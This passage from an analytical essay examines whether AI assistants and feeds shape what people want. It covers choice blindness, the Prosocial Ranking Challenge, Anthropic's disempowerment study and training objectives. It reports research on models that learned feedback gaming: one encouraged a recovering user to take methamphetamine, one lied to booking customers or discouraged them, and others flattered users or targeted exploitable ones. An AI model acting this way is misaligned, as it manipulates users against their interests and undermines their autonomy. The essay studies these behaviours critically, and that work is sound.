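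The best evidence on longer-term effects comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative rankings, which promoted content such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. Compared with the platforms' usual rankings, they reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but a little more on X. The extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which may have weakened the effects. But the study gives little support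 to the idea that replacing engagement ranking would quickly make people feel better or transform their politics.

### From pleasing people to changing them

Systems that learn from approval or engagement can learn to please people in ways that harm them, and to exploit those who reward this behaviour. The evidence for this is now good, and it is consistent across trained models, a major chatbot and several feeds. The evidence that such systems deliberately reshape what people want over months or years is much weaker.

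Williams and colleagues make this distinction too, calling what they found *feedback gaming* and saying that "tampering" would better describe deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences or values. In most of their settings, the model exploited wishes that the simulated user already had. For example, the gambler wanted permission to gamble, and the chatbot learned to give it. The booking setting comes closer to Ruth's case, because the model sometimes tried to make a customer lose interest in a trip it couldn't book. But the customer was simulated and the conversation ended after one or two of the model's replies, so nobody could check whether she still wanted to go to New York a month later.

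The researchers also tried training over up to ten steps, which should have given slower kinds of influence time to work. Training became unstable, and the models were not noticeably more harmful than those trained over one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That may be right, but for now the prediction that longer horizons encourage slower manipulation rests mainly on theory and on simulated recommenders.

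It is also unclear whether the models intended anything. The researchers had one model write out its reasoning before it replied. A restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine and exhausted, asked whether he should take a little more to get through the week. The model encouraged him, reasoning that this would help him keep his job and feel worthy and hopeful. It also mentioned keeping him coming back to therapy. Nearly all its justifications for harmful advice appealed to the user's well-being, so a system's stated concern for someone's welfare is poor evidence that it is acting in their interest. But the researchers had written a prompt that repeatedly pressed the model for its deepest motives, and the reasons a language model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

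Carroll and colleagues test for intent by blocking one method of influence and seeing whether the system finds another. The booking model seems to pass, because it switched to discouragement when the veto blocked lying, but the switch took place over many rounds of training, which rewarded discouragement once lying was ruled out. An assistant that switched from talking about fees to talking about night shifts during a single conversation would be much better evidence of planning.

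Evidence about real feeds is also mixed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* cites studies which found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so many of them may have been looking for such material. These findings cast doubt on the earlier, widely held view that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers to those channels. But a feed also influences whom people follow, as in the X experiment, so a subscription that looks like a free choice may have begun as a recommendation.

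A proper test of Ruth's case would compare an assistant trained on predicted life satisfaction with one trained on something else. A company would have to assign people to one or the other at random for many months, and ask both groups what they wanted to do with their lives as well as how satisfied they were. OpenAI spotted its sycophantic model within two days, partly because users complained. If an assistant slowly talked people out of their ambitions, its ratings would go up and very few users would complain.

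## Can people tell when their preferences have been shaped?

Ruth could complain about her assistant only if she noticed what it was doing. Two of the four signs that she chose freely, having open options and making her own decision, are facts a friend could check. The other two, feeling in control and being glad afterwards, depend on what Ruth reports about herself. Psychologists have tested how reliable such reports are, with mixed results.

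### Feeling in control

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a common theory of how people keep track of what they do. Before we act, we simulate the result we expect, and afterwards we compare the simulation with what happens. Someone who reaches for a beer and picks up a glass of milk knows at once that something is wrong. When the result matches the simulation, we usually feel that we were in control.

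The comparison can mislead us even in simple tasks. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. They were very confident in these rejections, which changed their later preferences. They seem to have judged the outcome by the movement that led to it.

A career decision involves no wrong movement, so this experiment doesn't apply directly to Ruth, but one consequence of the theory does. The comparison starts from what a person intends, regardless of where that intention came from. Ruth meant to apply for the school job, applied and got it, so her intention matched what she did and what happened. Her feeling of control could therefore have been accurate about her actions and still have given her no information about how her ambition changed.

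Mitelut and colleagues think people can go on feeling in control after they have lost it. They propose a test for this loss, in which a system has pre-empted someone's agency once it can predict her future choices accurately enough (they suggest 30% as an example). This test seems to measure predictability rather than control. A man who knows that his wife will order the fish isn't controlling her, and an assistant could steer Ruth towards teaching without being able to predict what she would do on any given day.

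### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose and why. Johansson and colleagues showed this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

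People immediately objected to only 13% of the 354 swaps. Even those who had unlimited time and were choosing between very different faces caught no more than 27%. Most people explained their "choice", and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations must have been made up, such as saying that a woman's dark hair was the attraction after picking the blonde. This effect is known as *choice blindness*.

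Others have repeated the experiment with different people and materials. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated it in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* used altered ratings. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues changed Swedish voters' answers to a political survey during an election campaign (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues did the same in Argentina, in the street and online (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran the most recent version, in Germany (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, 2025).

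| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Alterations people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | 13% at once, 26% at most |
| Taya and colleagues | Choices between two options | 17% at once |
| Hall and colleagues | Political opinions | 22% at most |
| *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* | Ratings | About 59% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in the street | Political opinions | 40% |
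| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political opinions | 45% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between colour photographs | 56% at once |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choices between faces | 60% at once |

The basic effect has replicated, but its size varies a great deal. The methods vary too. For example, the online study counted people as noticing an alteration if they asked to change the answer.

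People can fail to notice changes even to opinions they have thought about. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), participants filled in a paper survey of moral views that secretly reversed two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

The effects on what people later want or do are weaker. The Swedish voters' intentions shifted after they saw a summary of their altered answers, but the Argentine voters' did not. In that study, by Rieznik and colleagues, trained magicians stopped 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential run-off. None of those who supported a candidate switched to the other, and some said their feelings about the other party were too strong. People were also more likely to catch an alteration if they felt strongly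 about the statement. Detection rose from 14% for the weakest opinions to 40% for the strongest. In Singapore, the extra liking for swapped options lasted minutes, not days or weeks. A choice of career is more like a vote for a president than a preference for one stranger's face, so these results give some support to the sceptics.

### Noticing without saying so

Grassi and colleagues suspected that people notice many more swaps than they mention. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture in 8 of 30 rounds. Participants reported 56% of these swaps at the time. When the researchers later showed them all the pairs and asked which ones the computer had switched, participants picked out 84% of the swaps and rarely chose an unswitched pair. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps, whether or not they reported them.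 Those who had kept quiet mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they failed to report. They call this conclusive evidence of hidden detection, but the evidence is much weaker for faces, which the original study used. In their second experiment, with black-and-white portraits, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and about a third of all their guesses were wrong. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so this may understate what they noticed. Wider pupils aren't clear evidence of detection either, since an earlier eye-tracking study took them as a sign of mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Probably some people do miss the swap when the options are forgettable, and far fewer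 do when the options are easy to tell apart.

Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the person they are dealing with. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Someone who trusts the person in charge may doubt her own memory first. In Buenos Aires, people who spotted a wrong answer assumed they had made the mistake, and none suspected a trick. Users would similarly doubt themselves before doubting an assistant that had been right about lesson plans for months.

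On either interpretation, people readily give reasons for choices they did not make. Ten people in the German photograph experiment reported none of the swaps at the time, though all of them later said they had noticed. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. So Ruth may have good reasons for running a department, but they are poor evidence of how she came to want the job. Westlund's test of autonomy is whether a person is ready to answer for her commitments, and it is easier to pass than it looks.

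The card trick produces a definite mismatch seconds after a definite choice. Ruth's ambition, by contrast, faded over eight months, and no single evening would have been different enough from the one before to surprise her.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people while they are still working out what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the writers' answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

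*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that other experiments have found similar shifts on a range of social issues, often without users being aware of the model's influence. Researchers still lack a detailed account of how this happens as an assistant introduces new ideas, according to the paper. One possibility comes from *Depolarizing American voters*, a choice-blindness study that gave people false feedback about their survey answers. They came to see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. The paper's explanation is that people infer their views from their own responses. Someone who has just put her name to a post praising social media might likewise infer that she approves of it.

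These experiments are a better model of Ruth's situation than the card trick, because nobody replaces a choice after it has been made. The assistant offers a sentence, and the writer herself decides to accept it. However, Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes soon after the writing task, and most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within months. An opinion about social media is also much less central to most people's lives than a vocation.

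Warning people might help, since Marchant and colleagues' results suggest that people object more readily once they have a reason to doubt the source. But a writer who is warned that her assistant is biased still doesn't know which ideas in her post she would have had without it. She may discount its suggestions too little and keep the bias, or too much and reject good ones. The problem would be worse for Ruth, because her assistant's suggestions about fees and exams were true.

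### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments can show that people overlook an influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, while their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud were based elsewhere.)

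They say that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less true to her own values, or her actions less in keeping with those values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could go wrong in three ways:

- *Reality distortion.* It leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there.
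- *Value judgement distortion.* She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the conversation presses her, without her realising, into putting economic needs first.
- *Action distortion.* She wants to protect the forest but is short of time, so she asks the assistant to write her public comment, and it doesn't express her position.

It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

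Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

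Users had usually asked for what they got. Reality distortion mostly came from the assistant agreeing with users' existing beliefs, for example that relatives or government agents were conspiring against them. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its answer, or asked what to text someone they were dating and sent its suggestion word for word. They rarely pushed back. Most clearly knew they were taking advice, so this is a different problem from influence that people don't notice.

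Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken a distorted action. The researchers found no such cases for value judgements in the December sample. They think the true rates are higher, because many people never realise what happened or don't go back and tell the assistant.

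Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so their method would probably miss Ruth, whose conversations would each look harmless on their own. They call for research that follows people across many sessions. Until someone does that, we can learn little about slow influence from the low rates.

### What users approve of

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Across all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Companies that train on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour.

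When users appeared to have actually adopted distorted value judgements or taken distorted actions, however, approval was well below average. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when users had come to hold false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The low ratings suggest that people object when they recognise that something has gone wrong, which is encouraging. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Someone who acted against her values and never realised it would not be in the group.

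The ratings have other limits. Each one applies to a whole conversation, so a user might have been thanking the assistant for something else. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to her.

Controlled experiments can compare what people want after receiving different kinds of advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this for flattering advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025). As Sharma and colleagues summarise the results, people who talked to a sycophantic model about a real conflict became less willing to repair it. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister and is told by an assistant that she was right cannot know that another adviser would have persuaded her to apologise. The conversation gives her no reason to trust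 the assistant less, and she may well go back to it after the next quarrel.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind companies use in training would give high scores to the replies users like. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over, such as a user asking to be told what to do. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged whether each reply was disempowering. The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which takes $N$ of the replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for replies that score well. The share of disempowering replies among those kept would therefore rise with $N$ if the reward model favoured them and fall if it penalised them.

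The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not push Claude much towards or away from disempowering answers. Raw thumbs-up ratings might suggest a stronger push towards them. A company that wants assistants to leave people in charge would therefore have to train for that separately. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the judging model sometimes rated replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

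### When gladness and regret are good evidence

Ruth's gladness is good evidence that she chose freely only if she would probably have felt differently had someone steered her. Suppose that 90% of teachers who give up medicine after thinking it over alone are glad two years later, compared with 40% of those whom a pushy recruiter talked into it. (These figures are invented.) If we know that a teacher decided in one of these two ways, learning that she is glad multiplies the odds that she decided alone by $90/40$, or 2.25. Learning that she isn't glad multiplies the odds that the recruiter was responsible by $60/10$, or 6.

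Suppose the recruiter is replaced by an assistant trained to raise later satisfaction, and 85% of the people it steers end up glad. If she is glad, the odds that she decided alone rise by a factor of only $90/85$, about 1.06, so her gladness is almost no evidence. If she is not glad, the odds that she was steered rise by a factor of $15/10$, or 1.5. As a system gets better at leaving people content, both gladness and regret become less useful for detecting whether it steered them.

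Regret is the more informative of the two in this example, but it can mislead us too. Many of the people who regretted sending Claude's messages had been blocked or rejected, or had made a quarrel worse. If the reply had been kind, some of them might have thought the same message expressed them perfectly. People also regret decisions they made entirely by themselves. Regret is better evidence of outside influence when it concerns how someone decided than when it only concerns how things turned out. One of these users, for example, wished she had listened to her own intuition.

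A person's gladness about a change in her preferences counts for more when she knows how the system influenced her and judges the change by standards that the system didn't give her. A reliable record of what she used to want would also help. People in the political experiments often believed an altered questionnaire over their own memory, so the assistant's summary of Ruth's old ambitions would not be enough. A letter she wrote in her first month about why she wanted to be a doctor, and kept in a drawer, would at least show her how much her ambitions had changed.

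Ruth wouldn't learn from the letter what had influenced her. Jakesch and colleagues could trace people's opinions to the writing assistant because they gave different people different assistants and compared the groups. Ruth can't make that comparison from her own life alone, however carefully she thinks about it.

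## What changes when one system serves a billion people?

When one company's assistant talks to a billion people, influences too weak to matter in any one life can change what a population wants. The company can also learn things about influence that no friend could. Friends influence only a few people each, in different directions, and nobody proposes to inspect them. There is more reason to worry about the assistant, even if it influences each user less than a good friend would.

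### Steady pushes and random ones

Chance remarks, good lessons and bad nights' sleep shift people's preferences even without AI. Most of these small influences pull in different directions. In the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, nudges 1/200 the size of the random influences were enough to make one option dominant.

Suppose each random influence moves a preference up or down by a typical amount $\sigma$, with an average of zero, and that none depends on any other. Because they partly cancel, $n$ of them produce a typical total of $\sigma\sqrt n$. A push of $\sigma/200$ that always goes the same way produces $n\sigma/200$. The two are equal when

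$$\frac{n\sigma}{200}=\sigma\sqrt n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=200^2=40{,}000$$

| Number of influences | Total of steady pushes (in $\sigma$) | Typical total of random influences (in $\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,200,000,000 | 6,000,000 | about 35,000 |

At one a day, 40,000 influences would take nearly 110 years. The calculation also assumes that their effects last. If only 40% of each effect remains after a month, as with a persuasive conversation, daily pushes level off at a total of about $0.17\sigma$, while the random influences keep the preference fluctuating by about $4\sigma$. A push this small therefore poses little risk to a single person.

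The accumulation of small effects probably doesn't fully explain Mitelut and colleagues' result either. Over the 10,000 steps of their simulation, a steady push would add up to only about half the typical random drift. But their AI favoured whichever option had already drifted ahead, so it could amplify chance movements without having to overcome them.

The same calculation gives a very different result if we count people instead of days. If a system pushes 40,000 people once each, the pushes move their combined total as much as chance does. With 1.2 billion people, the pushes move the total about 170 times as much as chance does, though none of those people could detect the push in her own life.

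This assumes that chance affects each person separately, but a recession or a popular drama about surgeons can move millions of people together. If such shared events account for 1% of the variation in each day's influences, the push takes about 400 days to overtake them in the population's average. If the effects also fade as fast as those of a conversation, the push never overtakes them. The average then keeps fluctuating with events, but around a point that the push has moved. A weak push therefore matters much more if its effects last.

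### Small effects on many people

Facebook ran the best-known experiment on this during the 2010 US congressional elections, reported in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). The site showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with the faces of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. People who saw the faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than people who saw no message. The message without faces made no difference.

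From this, the researchers estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. The direct figure is lower than 0.39% of 60 million because they counted no effect on people they couldn't match to the records. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error on the direct effect from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. But Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found a similar effect in the 2012 presidential election. The estimated effect per person was smaller, at 0.24 points, but the number of extra voters it produced directly rose to 90,000 because Facebook had grown so much.

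The message was neutral and encouraged something most people already approve of. The result is evidence of how small effects add up, but it tells us little about changing anyone's values.

An ordinary experiment would have missed an effect of this size. To reliably detect a change of 0.39 percentage points in something that half of people do, researchers need about 260,000 people in each group. The largest test of AI persuasion had 77,000 people in total, and the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources had 23,000. Sceptics can use such studies to show that the effect on a typical person is small, but they can't use them to show that the total effect across all users is small.

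OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of them are considering a demanding change of career, and that ChatGPT leads one in 200 of these people to drop a plan they would otherwise have pursued. That would be 60,000 people dropping their plans. A careers teacher who advised 30 such people a year and discouraged them at the same rate would lead one person to drop a plan about every seven years. Nobody knows the real figures for ChatGPT. It may discourage nobody, or encourage more people than it discourages.

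### The same leaning for everyone

If everyone consults the same assistant, no other adviser's bias offsets its own. The world's careers teachers also reach a great many people, but their biases differ. One overrates medicine, another thinks law is the only respectable profession, and a third tells everybody to learn a trade. If 1,000 advisers have independent biases, the bias of their average advice is only about 1/32 of a typical adviser's.

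Some of that bias comes from the way companies train models. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that developers average the preferences of a few thousand people and apply the result to billions. If 60% of the raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, the model learns to be direct with everybody.

The clearest recent evidence of a shared leaning comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which used 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared the results using software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map.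 The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. All three models moved the essays much further, in one common direction, to a part of the map with no human essays. Even when asked only to correct grammar, models sometimes changed a writer's conclusion.

In a second study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users of the chatbot than among people without it. Heavy users thought their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Participants chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. People who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one.

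*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull in simulated discussions, where a model told to be neutral moved like-minded groups away from extreme views. Many people would welcome this moderation, but it moves everyone towards what one model treats as the middle.

Findings about essays and simulated opinions may not apply to ambitions. An assistant like Ruth's could also steer all its users towards ambitions that are easier to satisfy without making the users more alike. It might encourage Ruth to run a department, a novelist to go into advertising and a sprinter to take up coaching. A researcher who looked only for growing similarity between users would miss this.

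### What a company can learn from its users

A tactic that works on one person in 10,000 would work on 120,000 of a service's 1.2 billion users, which may be enough for a system to learn what those people have in common. A company with 1,000 users could hardly discover the tactic, and it is useless to a careers teacher, who will probably never meet anyone it works on. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target exploitable users who made up 2% of its simulated population, and a large service could find much smaller groups.

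Experiments also become more precise. With 1,000 people in each group, a company can reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points in something that half of people do. With 10 million in each group, it can detect 0.06 points. Facebook's researchers needed a very large number of users to find that friends' faces mattered and that the plain message did nothing. Ruth's company wouldn't even need to run a deliberate experiment. A model that predicts satisfaction from millions of conversations could detect that a remark about fees has more effect after a bad week, and training could use this without any employee knowing.

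Personalisation could reduce the shared leaning while making this problem worse. Gârbacea wants models to learn what each user prefers, so that people with unusual tastes don't get answers designed for an average user. She accepts that this risks manipulating people psychologically and locking them into their present values, but thinks developers can manage these risks by limiting personalisation. Yet a system that can predict exactly what Ruth wants is better able both to help her get it and to change what she wants. In political experiments so far, personal data has done little to make chatbots more persuasive, but those chatbots talked to each person for only minutes and had no record of what had persuaded them before.

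Having many users can also help a company discover that it is doing harm. For example, it could notice that teachers who use its assistant lose interest in other careers slightly more often than teachers who don't. This comparison requires a large enough group of teachers who don't use the assistant.

### Nobody left to compare with

In 2010, Facebook withheld the message from about 1% of the adults in the experiment, which let researchers measure its direct effect on voting. But the message still influenced these people through their friends. An average user had about ten close friends on the site, most of whom had seen the message, and Bond and colleagues estimate that each close friend who saw it made a person 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. A simple comparison of the groups misses this indirect effect because it reached both, so the researchers had to estimate it separately.

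As an assistant spreads, the people who don't use it become fewer and less typical, and even they read what users write and work in offices that users run. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare human and AI revisions because someone had kept essays from 2021. Nobody can collect more of those, and hardly anybody kept comparable records of people's ambitions. The inaction baseline also becomes harder to estimate, because if a whole generation grows up with an assistant, there will be no comparable people without one to observe. A company could still withhold a particular version from a random group of users, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the results.

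Preferences that a system has shaped can also end up in its training data. Companies train models on users' ratings and on published writing, and more of both now comes from people who use the models. Suppose a company builds each new model to match its users' attitudes to risk, but training always leaves the model one point more cautious than they are, and users then move a fifth of the way towards it. After ten models, users will be two points more cautious than when they started. An auditor who compared each new model with its current users would find the same one-point gap every time, and might well conclude that users' attitudes were not changing.

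*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) formally models a loop of this kind for language. In the model, the outcome depends on whether users share one assistant or have personalised ones, and on whether their writing affects how the assistant behaves later. A shared assistant may make each person easier to understand but reduce variety across the population. Personalisation can preserve that variety under some conditions.

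### Who gave the company this power?

Pettit would object that the company has unchecked power over Ruth. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar think its power over the public is the more serious problem. Writing about targeted advertising and recommender systems before ChatGPT appeared, they describe *stochastic manipulation*, which has a low chance of changing any particular person's behaviour but can have a considerable effect on a group's. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals, because an attempt to manipulate someone shows her less disrespect if it is unlikely to work. They are more troubled that a few people can influence whole populations without having been given the authority to do so.

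Benn and Lazar argue that individual consent, such as agreeing to terms of service, can't justify this kind of power, because a model trained on some people's data can make predictions about the rest. If one in five teachers shared their data, Ruth's company could learn what makes teachers content, and Ruth would gain little by withholding hers. Her only real alternative would be to stop using such services. Benn and Lazar conclude that people have to decide collectively how companies may use this data and influence. They add that democracy suffers even if the influence is weak, because people stop taking their opponents' arguments seriously when they think those opponents are being manipulated.

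Most of the sceptics' evidence doesn't undermine this argument, because it doesn't depend on large effects on individuals. But it fits an advertisement better than Ruth's assistant, which worked on her for eight months and changed something central to her life. Benn and Lazar accept that a manipulated person loses just as much autonomy whether or not the attempt was likely to succeed, so Ruth has a complaint of her own as well as a share in the public one. They also see no easy remedy, because anyone able to control the companies would need great power over people's digital lives, and they are at least as wary of governments having that power as they are of companies having it.

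Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario they call *gradual disempowerment*, in which people could lose influence over society more permanently. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI systems displace people from more and more roles in the economy and culture. Institutions then depend less on people, who become less able to keep those institutions in line with human values.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people working alone compete with people who work with AI. If those who use AI produce more, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they may win anyway. Science may offer an early example. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study which found that AI use increased individual researchers' output and citations three to five times, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. In their own analysis of reviews for a leading machine-learning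 conference, AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average than human ones and put less weight on clarity and significance. (They relied on software to identify the AI-written reviews, and it can make mistakes.)

Preference change could make this loss of influence harder to notice. People influence institutions partly by acting on what they want, when they vote, buy, complain or apply. If thousands of teachers like Ruth lose interest in medicine, medical schools will receive fewer applications and reasonably infer that fewer people want to be doctors. The schools would be responding to people's real preferences, but the assistant would have partly shaped them. Some examples suggest that gradual disempowerment could happen, but nobody has yet shown that society is on course for it.

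### Rivals, different models and friends

People who dislike one assistant can switch to another, which should limit what any company can do, but for now one product has a large lead. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that the app had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. Even without that lead, competition corrects faults that customers notice, and Ruth is pleased with her assistant. By its maker's predictions, she would have been less satisfied with a rival that didn't change her ambition. Companies that compete on long-term satisfaction could therefore end up competing to change people's preferences.

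A variety of models would help more if they leaned in different directions, but the three that Abdulhai and colleagues tested leaned the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that people can't count on different leading models to give varied answers to open-ended questions. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the resemblance to shared designs, training objectives and fine-tuning methods, and cites a study in which models' answers to creativity tests were much more alike than people's. However, in the simulated group discussions, the results correlated least between a European model and an American one, so models from different places might cancel some of each other's biases.

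Friends and family may be the best protection. Ruth's mother could have reminded her that she had wanted to be a doctor since she was twelve. If the people around Ruth pull her back each month by a tenth of the distance she has moved, a push of one point a month can never move her more than ten points. But if those people take advice from the same assistant, the position they pull her back to will move as well. Friends can also pass an influence on. Facebook's message in 2010 produced over four times as many extra votes through close friends as it did directly.

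## Can better objectives, company rules or laws prevent it?

Removing the assistant's incentive to change Ruth's ambition would be safer than relying on her friends. Engineers might do that by training it on a different objective. If they can't, companies can write rules for their models, and governments can ban some kinds of influence.

### Eight ways of keeping score

When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, an objective has to favour some of her judgements over others. The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, including the real-time reward used in Bob's case.

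| Objective | Whose judgement counts | The idea | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | People judge better in hindsight | It ignores what she thought before the system changed her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If new preferences never count, there is no point in creating them | It can hold her to old preferences, or change her while serving them |
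| Natural-shifts reward | The person's as she would have become without the system | She can develop, but the system gains nothing from new preferences it creates | It gives up on improving her preferences, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided her preferences develop as they would have anyway | The system helps without influencing | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
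| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change her | It still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Her wisest self should decide | Somebody has to choose that self, and the system may still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the system could bring about | The system should act only if no version would rather it did nothing | A single objection can block any help |

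Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or impressed them. Ruth's company also uses final reward, since only what she reports years later affects the score.

Natural-shifts reward is the least obvious of the eight. It scores each step by the preferences a person might have had by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by how likely each would have been:

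$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{noop})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Suppose that without the assistant's influence, Ruth would have an 80% chance of still wanting to be a doctor two years later and a 20% chance of losing interest. The school job would then score $0.8\times6.0+0.2\times7.6=6.32$. The assistant couldn't raise this to 7.6 by talking her out of medicine, because her change of mind wouldn't affect the weights.

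Engineers could train a system on any objective that scores a whole history without needing a new kind of training. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen such an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process whose state includes everything that has happened so far. Choosing the objective is harder. Bob's and Diana's cases have identical numbers, so a system whose objective uses only those numbers must either influence both people or leave both alone.

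### The would-be poet

Under initial reward, the company would score everything by the preferences Ruth had on her first evening, so the assistant would gain nothing by making her fonder of teaching. But Carroll and colleagues show that serving someone's initial preferences can still change those preferences.

In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

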